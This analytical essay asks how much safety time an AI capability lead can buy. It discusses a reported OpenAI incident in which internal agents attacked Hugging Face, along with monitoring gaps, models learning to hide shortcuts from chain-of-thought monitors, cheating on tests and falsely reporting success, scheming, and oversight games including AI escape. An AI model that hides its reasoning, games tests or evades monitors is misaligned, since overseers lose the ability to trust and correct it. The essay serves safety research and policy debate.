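In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI had already tightened its rules in August. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which has a model try many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. For models in the class of the newer GPT-6 Astra, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools.

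### The developer pays for the delay

When a company stops a test, it bears the cost immediately through idle staff and delayed releases. If stopping prevents an accident, much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Suppose an alert signals a 5% chance of an accident unless the company stops the test for a day, which would cost it $2 million. The accident would cost the company $10 million and other people $90 million. Stopping would save the company only $0.5 million on average, so it would lose money by stopping, even though the average saving for everyone combined, $5 million, exceeds the cost.

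Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity can make a company bear some of the harm it causes outsiders. OpenAI's incident led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and the company says the incident also caused significant cost and delays to its research. But a manager deciding whether to stop a run first sees the certain losses from delay.

This conflict of interest also affects reviewers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that exists on paper while the reviewers lack the time, evidence, authority or incentives to judge for themselves. OpenAI's on-call staff had evidence in June, but the company later decided to clarify who can stop a run, which suggests that their authority was less clear.

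Company leaders describe the same conflict between firms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The article also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

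A chemical company faces the same conflict, so it doesn't depend on how capable AI is. But more capable AI raises the stakes on both sides, because a company earns more from a month with a better model and an accident can do more damage. A comfortable lead would ease the conflict, but the leading American companies are so close to each other that the national lead doesn't give any of them much comfort. The national lead doesn't necessarily reassure the government either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", although American models were months ahead at the time.

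### Developers decide what outsiders see

METR's investigation shows how much access a company can give and how much control it keeps. OpenAI invited three researchers to work at its offices for six days over three visits. It gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The researchers praised OpenAI's openness.

OpenAI also chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. To protect its intellectual property, it let them publish only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

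The terms of the investigation also excluded OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did in July, but the public account of which employees knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

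The law fills only part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis that found no public documents showing who inside the companies does this work. Many other rules apply only when a company releases a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the one that led the attack. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent investigators look for the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Others propose placing evaluators inside the companies.

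A legislature could require developers to give outside investigators more access regardless of how capable AI is or who is ahead, but in practice a lead makes openness harder. Investigators need to see a model's raw reasoning and how its developer trained it, which a rival could use to catch up. A government that wants to protect its lead will have some sympathy with a company that refuses to share this information.

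### Agents work faster than people can read

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board in five days. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 583 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. The records of the agents' reasoning were far longer. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. An engineer may be able to understand any page of that code but not have time to read most of it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted in the paper, wrote, "I myself barely look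 at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects. As the amount of code grew, people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of how carefully people review code, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about good code.

Agents also create more kinds of things to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone overseeing an older system checks one answer, such as a risk score, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a long series of actions, each of which can affect the next.

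Companies can have AI monitors read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious, but people still have to investigate the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that human reviewers cover only part of what developers' monitors flag. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor flags 1% of them. Reviewers who can investigate 200 cases a day get through a fifth of the alerts. If the company runs ten times as many tasks, the same reviewers get through a fiftieth. The 30-minute rule would also become unworkable if severe alerts were common, because staff would be pausing research all day.

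Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and ask the people responsible for it to explain, without help from AI, its design and how it works. If they can't do this between them, work on the research stops until they can, and a team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything. The audits sample the work, so nobody has to read all of it. But to pass them honestly, a company would have to slow down enough for its staff to understand what they are doing.

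The amount of AI work that needs checking grows with capability, because better agents can work longer without help. It also depends on how many agents a company chooses to run. A compute lead makes oversight harder if the leader uses its extra chips to run more agents. The leader could instead slow down by running fewer agents at once and using the extra chips for monitoring, which would directly make oversight easier.

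### Training can remove the warning and leave the behaviour

Today's models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text often reveals when a model is taking a forbidden shortcut. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reported that an ordinary language model was very good at spotting such shortcuts by reading another model's reasoning. But penalising the shortcuts found this way can teach the monitored model to hide them.

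In an invented example, a model earns 1 point for passing a test. It passes 30% of the time if it works honestly and 80% if it cheats. The developer subtracts 0.6 points whenever the model mentions cheating in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
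| Cheats without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work, but silent cheating still pays best. A larger penalty wouldn't change that.

Google found something similar in a real model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If those signs are a good guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only mentions would have wrongly concluded that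 shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run for a model that Google never put into production. But mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

Other developers have made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident. OpenAI also let graders see the reasoning during some of its training. It checked for damage and concluded that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. So the mistake doesn't always make the reasoning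 useless for monitoring, at least as far as current tests can detect.

Developers can prevent the accident by not showing graders the model's reasoning, but that may not be enough. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* describes experiments that penalised only the model's final output. The model couldn't complete the tasks without the penalised behaviour, so if it scored well while a monitor found nothing in its reasoning, the behaviour must have become hidden. The experiments showed that this can happen even when nobody trains on the reasoning.

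This difficulty grows with capability, whether or not a developer is ahead. If the model in the example could cheat successfully only 25% of the time without writing out its plan, honest work would be the better strategy. But models are becoming less dependent on written reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and at controlling what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

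### What the UK AI Security Institute expects

In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and other organisations, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. The table groups some of the main problems they found.

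| What overseers use today | How it could get worse |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Training distorts it, or new designs let models reason in internal states that people can't read |
| A model's actions | Watching actions alone misses harm that doesn't look obviously harmful |
| Tests before release | Models recognise that they are in a test and behave differently |
| Memories and messages in plain text | Models store memories in a form that people can't read, or keep changing as they learn on the job |
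| A model's internal activity | Models develop concepts that don't match human ones |
| Training models to be honest | Models behave honestly in training but not in real use |

The report estimates how likely each route is to reach a given severity before AI fully automates AI research. "Likely" means a chance of 55% to 75%. The estimates are expert judgements, not measured rates. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace text and whether monitoring actions could prevent enough harm by itself.

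UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor adds, as a personal view, that people can usually catch current models that deliberately do something bad. But the techniques depend on features of today's models that aren't guaranteed to last. By November, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) was citing recent evidence that people were becoming less able to understand frontier models from the models' written reasoning.

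Taylor and colleagues make four main recommendations to developers:

- Use a varied set of the techniques that already exist, so that one failure doesn't leave a model unwatched.
- Measure the features that each safety claim relies on, and forecast whether they will last.
- Keep the most informative signals out of training, keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened.
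- Research new techniques in case the current ones stop working.

The third could put a developer at a disadvantage. If hidden reasoning is cheaper to run or more powerful, a developer that keeps its models reasoning in text will fall behind one that doesn't. A developer with a long lead could accept that disadvantage, so this is one of the areas where being ahead could help oversight most. But the lead would have to last as long as the disadvantage does, and a few months may not be enough.

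### Are these just ordinary failures?

Someone who believes that a lead buys time can reply that much of this is bad engineering and management. OpenAI had working monitors but didn't switch them on for the tests. It also found that models' tendency to attack its infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In its repeated training accidents, Anthropic failed to follow its own plan. Taylor and colleagues agree that existing techniques could probably have prevented some past oversight failures. On this view, companies know how to fix these problems, and a few extra months would let them do it.

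The reply is right about many of the individual failures, but ordinary failures can still lead to a loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control over a company's internal AI as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes the AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. OpenAI could halt its agents once it understood what they were doing, but that was a week after they had broken into Hugging Face. As agents get faster, the same delay by managers will allow more damage.

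The failures also recur. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that the causes were not specific to OpenAI. Companies keep adding new kinds of tests, tools and training, and someone has to extend the safeguards to each one while colleagues wait to use it.

OpenAI published its main fixes, some of them unfinished, about five weeks after it discovered its role in the attack. More than five weeks had also passed between the first sighting in May and the alert that finally led it to stop the tests. OpenAI therefore had enough time to start on the fixes before the attack, but it started only after its agents had broken into another company.

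## How much time does oversight need, and can AI shorten the work?

OpenAI could probably have prevented much of the Hugging Face incident with tools it already had, but nobody has a reliable tool for checking research that no human reviewer can follow. Extra months would help with these two problems in different ways, so how much time oversight needs depends on what would solve each one.

### Research, reform and agreement

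Some difficulties call for research, some for changes in how companies and governments work, and some for an agreement between competitors.

| Difficulty | What would remove it | What better AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| People can't judge work beyond their own ability | Research into ways of checking it | Much of the research |
| Training teaches models to hide their reasoning | Research into training methods that don't do this | Much of the research |
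| Staff see a warning but let the test continue | Reform: clear authority to stop, and rules that require it | Faster alerts, which people still have to act on |
| Outsiders see only what the developer shows them | Reform: a legal right of access | Help with reading the records |
| A company that checks carefully falls behind one that doesn't | Agreement between competitors | Technology to verify that each side keeps its word |

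Better AI directly shortens only the research part of oversight work. An AI system that runs a hundred experiments overnight could save a research team months. It could also draft an audit law in a minute, but a legislature would still have to pass the law, and somebody would have to hire and train the auditors. Competitors could take a week to reach an agreement, or never reach one.

Many safeguards need more than one of these. To keep a model's reasoning readable, researchers have to find training methods that preserve it, and managers have to make every team use them. If unreadable reasoning turns out to be more powerful, competitors also have to agree not to use it. A leader could therefore finish the research and still not have working oversight.

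### Why Amodei thinks time is worth more now

Amodei writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the question was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all of these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, could read how about 1,200 agents had organised an attack.

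He hopes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that depends on developers spending the time on alignment. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wants some of the extra time for public debate about how society should use AI. Better models wouldn't speed up that debate much.

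His argument gives a good reason to think that a month of safety research is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023. By the same reasoning, a month in 2027 would be worth more still, because researchers would have better models to study. The case for slowing down before then depends on how dangerous those models would be.

### Why Lifland thinks it would take many years

In his second essay, Amodei writes that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them very small with the right choices. Lifland replies that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He doesn't think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even given the companies' plans to use AI for safety research.

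Amodei and Lifland partly disagree about how much safety is enough. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and each extra year of work halves it. Two years would bring it down to 5%, but getting it below 0.1% would take eight. On these invented numbers, a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei argues, but making it very small would take much longer, as Lifland argues. Amodei doesn't say that a year or two would make the risk very small. Lifland infers from the essay's few mentions of international coordination that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to be enough.

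Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what kind of problem this is. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's position as a theory that companies can make AI acceptably safe through operational excellence and moderate caution. If that's right, the work consists mostly of careful training, good monitoring and prompt responses to warnings, and a year or two is a long time. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires knowledge nobody has yet. If so, the work depends on scientific discoveries, which people can't schedule.

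Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but he doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. Tests on current models can't settle whether the methods will still work on much stronger ones. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it in his reply.

The disagreement matters because it affects whether the lead is long enough. If the United States can gain about a year, that would cover Amodei's lower estimate but fall slightly short of his upper one. It would fall far short of Lifland's, which is why he would rather pause now and try to negotiate with China.

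### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asks what safety researchers should do with whatever time the people in charge are willing and able to provide (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025).

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
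| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and raise capability slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a concentrated safety effort |
| C | A leading company that uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over quickly to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way |
| D | A small team in a company that is otherwise racing | Almost none | Use a little computing power to get safety research out of the models and prepare a plausibly safe handover |

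He adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort and the priority is to build political will. He estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These figures don't isolate the value of time, because a world that could agree on Plan A would also have more money, more staff and more careful leaders.

An American lead that provides seven months to about a year of time falls within Plan C or at the low end of Plan B. A leader acting alone cannot achieve Plan A. Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, partly because he considers both how likely and how dangerous each situation is.

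Ten years would also allow work that can't be done in a few months. Many people could spend years using AI of roughly human ability before anyone built something stronger, and institutions could adapt. Researchers could pursue slower alternatives to trusting AI, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). One tentative guess is that emulation would take three to five years with a huge effort and powerful AI.

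### How a company could spend a few months

Under Plan C, a company goes through four stages:

1. It prepares its tests and security while AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe or greatly speed up safety work.
2. Once AI makes its research staff about three times as productive, it gets as much safety work from its models as it can, and guards against sabotage. The most serious kind would be a model that secretly shapes its successor's goals.
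3. It stops raising capability when its AI could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust it. It spends most of its lead here.
4. It hands over the running of AI development to AI systems, with some of the lead left so that they don't have to rush.

During the pause, researchers would test whether their monitoring could stop a model trying to do damage. They would deliberately create misbehaving models and look for treatments that work. They would also test whether the AI gives good, honest answers to difficult questions when those answers are hard to check. The most worrying model would be one that schemes, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. Such a model would try to avoid being studied, so researchers would mostly have to experiment on imitations of it and hope that the results carry over.

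Like Carlsmith, supporters of this plan want to save restraint for the period when AI can help most with safety work. Raising capability further might not speed up that work. If people had to check everything the AI discovered, the work could go no faster than they could understand the results, however capable the AI was.

Slowing down sooner is sometimes better. If the company's security is poor and China advances mostly by copying, an early slowdown gives up little of the lead. If the controls are already failing, the company can't safely wait for better AI before slowing down. Even supporters of this plan admit that it doesn't ensure a high degree of safety, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome.

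In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) defends a broader version as a backup in case the world can't agree on a pause. He suggests that the leading companies that care about alignment should stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts, and that they should do so at the last possible moment, when AI on the brink of superintelligence can help with the research.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the careful companies must first build dangerous AI as fast as they can in order to have a lead to use at the end. He thinks this amounts in practice to the openly nationalistic case for racing, since both begin with the good side accelerating. The plans do differ at the end if the careful companies stop. But until then, an outsider would have trouble telling a company that intends to stop from one that doesn't.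 By the time the companies stopped, the acceleration would also have used up time that researchers could have spent on earlier models.

### Turning a capability lead into a safety lead

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. It could turn a capability lead into a safety lead, because the company with the best AI also has the best automated safety researchers. If AI tripled the speed of all the company's safety research, the company could do in seven months what would take 21 months at today's pace.

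People have few other ways to speed up oversight research as much as AI could. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think anyone is ready to align AI smarter than people. He hopes first to solve a problem he considers much easier, which is to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it.

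Transformer reports Carlsmith's point that AI capable and empowered enough to help much with oversight work would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people need a good deal of alignment before they can use it safely. The researchers the magazine interviewed knew of no public test for whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would count as good enough.

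AI agents are already doing some of this work well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to look for improvements. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used for training and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

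Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. The comparison shows that agents can already do useful work on this kind of problem quickly and cheaply, but eight hours is short for a research project, so it doesn't show that agents are better than people who have months.

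Public tests gave each of the ten problems a score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace with AI that builds itself, but acknowledges that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising. It's also hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, the question on which Amodei and Lifland disagree.

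Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly distinguishes running experiments from designing the tests. He considers current AI well suited to running experiments, but groups test design with conceptual work, which improves people's understanding of what they are aiming for and how to measure it. He treats training a particular system to be more aligned as a separate job, with its own risks if the AI doing it is subtly misaligned.

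The slowest part of the research therefore limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a project would take W months at today's pace, and AI does a fraction a of the work s times as fast. If the parts must be done in sequence, the project takes W(1 − a + a/s) months. The table uses s = 10.

| Share that AI speeds up | Two years of work takes | Ten years of work takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 120 months |
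| 50% | 13 months | 66 months |
| 70% | 9 months | 44 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 23 months |

If oversight needs two years of work, the work fits into a seven-month lead when AI can speed up about four fifths of it, and into a 13-month lead when AI can speed up about half. If oversight needs ten years of work, it doesn't fit into either lead, even when AI speeds up 90% of the work. Making the AI even faster would help less than finding ways for it to do more of the conceptual work.

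### Errors that nobody notices

AI could also finish the work quickly and get it wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI works with people to assess whether the next is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor. The paper argues that this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them.

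The difficulty lies in what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Someone improving a model's coding ability can run the code to see whether it works, but someone studying alignment can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour when the stakes are real.

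They expect AI's mistakes on such tasks to be harder to find than people's, for several reasons:

- Training rewards AI for research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model that it is in a test.
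- Copies of the same model share training and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- AI produces far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly.
- Some of its arguments may be beyond human understanding.

Current models already give reasons for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible.

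Shared mistakes matter most when people combine many results into one verdict. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, and AI researchers produce ten studies. Each study always finds an honest model safe, but has a 50% chance of wrongly finding a schemer safe. If the studies' errors are independent and all ten find the model safe, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every study will find the model safe even if it is scheming. The chance of scheming then falls only to about 9%, and ten more studies based on the same theory would barely change it. AI can produce such studies very quickly, but to get the chance much lower, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the theory.

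Human science has similar problems, and it usually corrects itself. Physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves until experiments and a better theory made them abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment lacks safe ways to discover such errors, since a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. This objection is stronger for future systems than for present ones. The Hugging Face attack exposed serious failures but did little economic damage. People can therefore still learn from mistakes while models are too weak to do irreversible harm, and a slowdown would prolong that period.

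EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled how bad behaviour might spread as AI does more of the work of building its successors. The model divides AI work into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Even cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, and monitoring removes some of them. On the group's central estimates, about 25% of AI work ends up uncooperative, above a somewhat arbitrary danger threshold of 10%. Either halving the accidents or making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring the share just under 10%.

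In the model's median bad case, the uncooperative share reaches 20% about 1.4 years after AI has doubled the speed of AI development; in the fastest, it takes five months. If that is roughly right, oversight could fail in about the time a lead can provide. Observed misbehaviour usually rises before this happens, but every good path in the model has a bad one that looks almost the same. The model probably exaggerates the present danger because it assumes all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which isn't true today.

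### When a weaker system oversees a stronger one

Companies hope to use AI systems they trust to check stronger ones they don't yet trust, an approach known as scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works as the capability gap between the two grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo score, as used in chess, for its skill on each side, and related these scores to its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard.

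The probability that an overseer with skill G beats an opponent with skill H is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The table gives the estimated success rates when the stronger system is 400 points ahead in general ability. On the leaderboard, a gap that large means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer succeeds | Whose play improves more with general ability |
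|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% | The overseer's |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The overseer's |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | The opponent's |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | The overseer's |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

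These figures already allow for oversight in several steps, all of which have to succeed. In each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. In an invented example, the system to be checked is 600 points ahead of the trusted one, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the system it checks. The two columns differ in how well the overseer does against an opponent of equal general ability.

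| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |

If the task favours the overseer, smaller steps nearly double the chance of success. A leader that slows down can take smaller steps because it has time to train and check models in between. If the task doesn't favour the overseer, each extra step only adds another chance to fail. A more gradual approach therefore can't help until researchers find ways to check models that favour the overseer, and even then oversight in the example fails more often than it succeeds.

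Engels and colleagues also work out what happens when a developer takes the same risk repeatedly. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of escaping control for good, the developer's chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 14 generations. With a new generation every four months, that would take about four and a half years. Doubling the interval would double the time, but only better oversight would reduce the risk from each generation.

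The percentages are poor guides to current systems. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and told them to misbehave, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to people. Stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they didn't hide working flaws any better. The finding that success depends heavily on the task is more useful, because researchers may be able to make oversight easier by changing what they ask the overseer to do.

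### Proofs that a simple program can check

Mathematics has the best example of such a task. A mathematician, or an AI system, can write a proof in a formal language in which every step follows a fixed rule. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules. Neither the checker nor the person who runs it needs to understand the proof or be able to find one.

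Formal proof checking doesn't get weaker as AI gets stronger. Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but a checker built before 2024 could test a formal proof from any future system. An AI can convince people of a false proof by writing persuasively, but that doesn't work on a sound checker. The person running the checker also doesn't have to stay alert through thousands of correct steps.

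People still have to state what they want proved. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so the checker will accept the proof. The company also has to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but for payment software somebody also has to think of refunds, which the programmers in the earlier experiment often overlooked.

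Nobody knows how to write such a statement for most of what people want from advanced AI. "This model won't deceive its users" would need an exact definition of deception, a description of every situation the model might face, and some way to reason about the model's billions of numbers, which nobody designed individually. A proof about a simplified version would be certain, but people would still have to judge whether the simplification left out anything that mattered, which is one of the fuzzy judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

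Formal proofs could still save a leader a lot of time on the software around a model. A company could have AI rewrite the systems that confine its agents and record their actions, then have it prove that an agent can't switch off the recording or send messages outside permitted channels. The company would have to describe those channels correctly and trust the hardware. Reviewers could then stop searching that code for hidden flaws and spend more time on the agents' decisions.

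## What do formal models of AI races say about a leader?

The earlier calculations of how long a leader could wait mostly treated the rival's speed as fixed, but real rivals react to what the leader does. A leader that takes more care is easier to overtake, and a rival that notices this may take less care in order to get ahead. Game theorists study such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In their models of AI races, rivalry makes developers less careful, but a lead reduces the danger in some models and not in others.

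### Safety equals the lead divided by enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Several later models build on theirs, which uses three quantities:

- A team's capability is how good it is at building AI.
- Its safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
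- Enmity, e, is how much worse a rival's safe success is than the team's own. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

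Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can accept defeat. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. The follower can instead cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, win the race with the higher score, and get about s − Δ.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

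| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60% |

If the leader in the second row tried a safety level of 0.9, the follower would get 0.675 by accepting defeat and 0.7 by undercutting, so it would undercut.

The same numbers can be converted to months: if taking every precaution would delay a team by 35 months, a lead of 0.2 is seven months. With enmity of 1, the leader spends seven months on safety, the same as its lead. With enmity of 0.25, it spends 28 months, four times its lead, and stays in front because the follower spends 21. A leader can therefore spend longer on safety than the length of its lead when its rival also prefers to be careful.

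### More information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum, then calculate the chance of disaster in three situations. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
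|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

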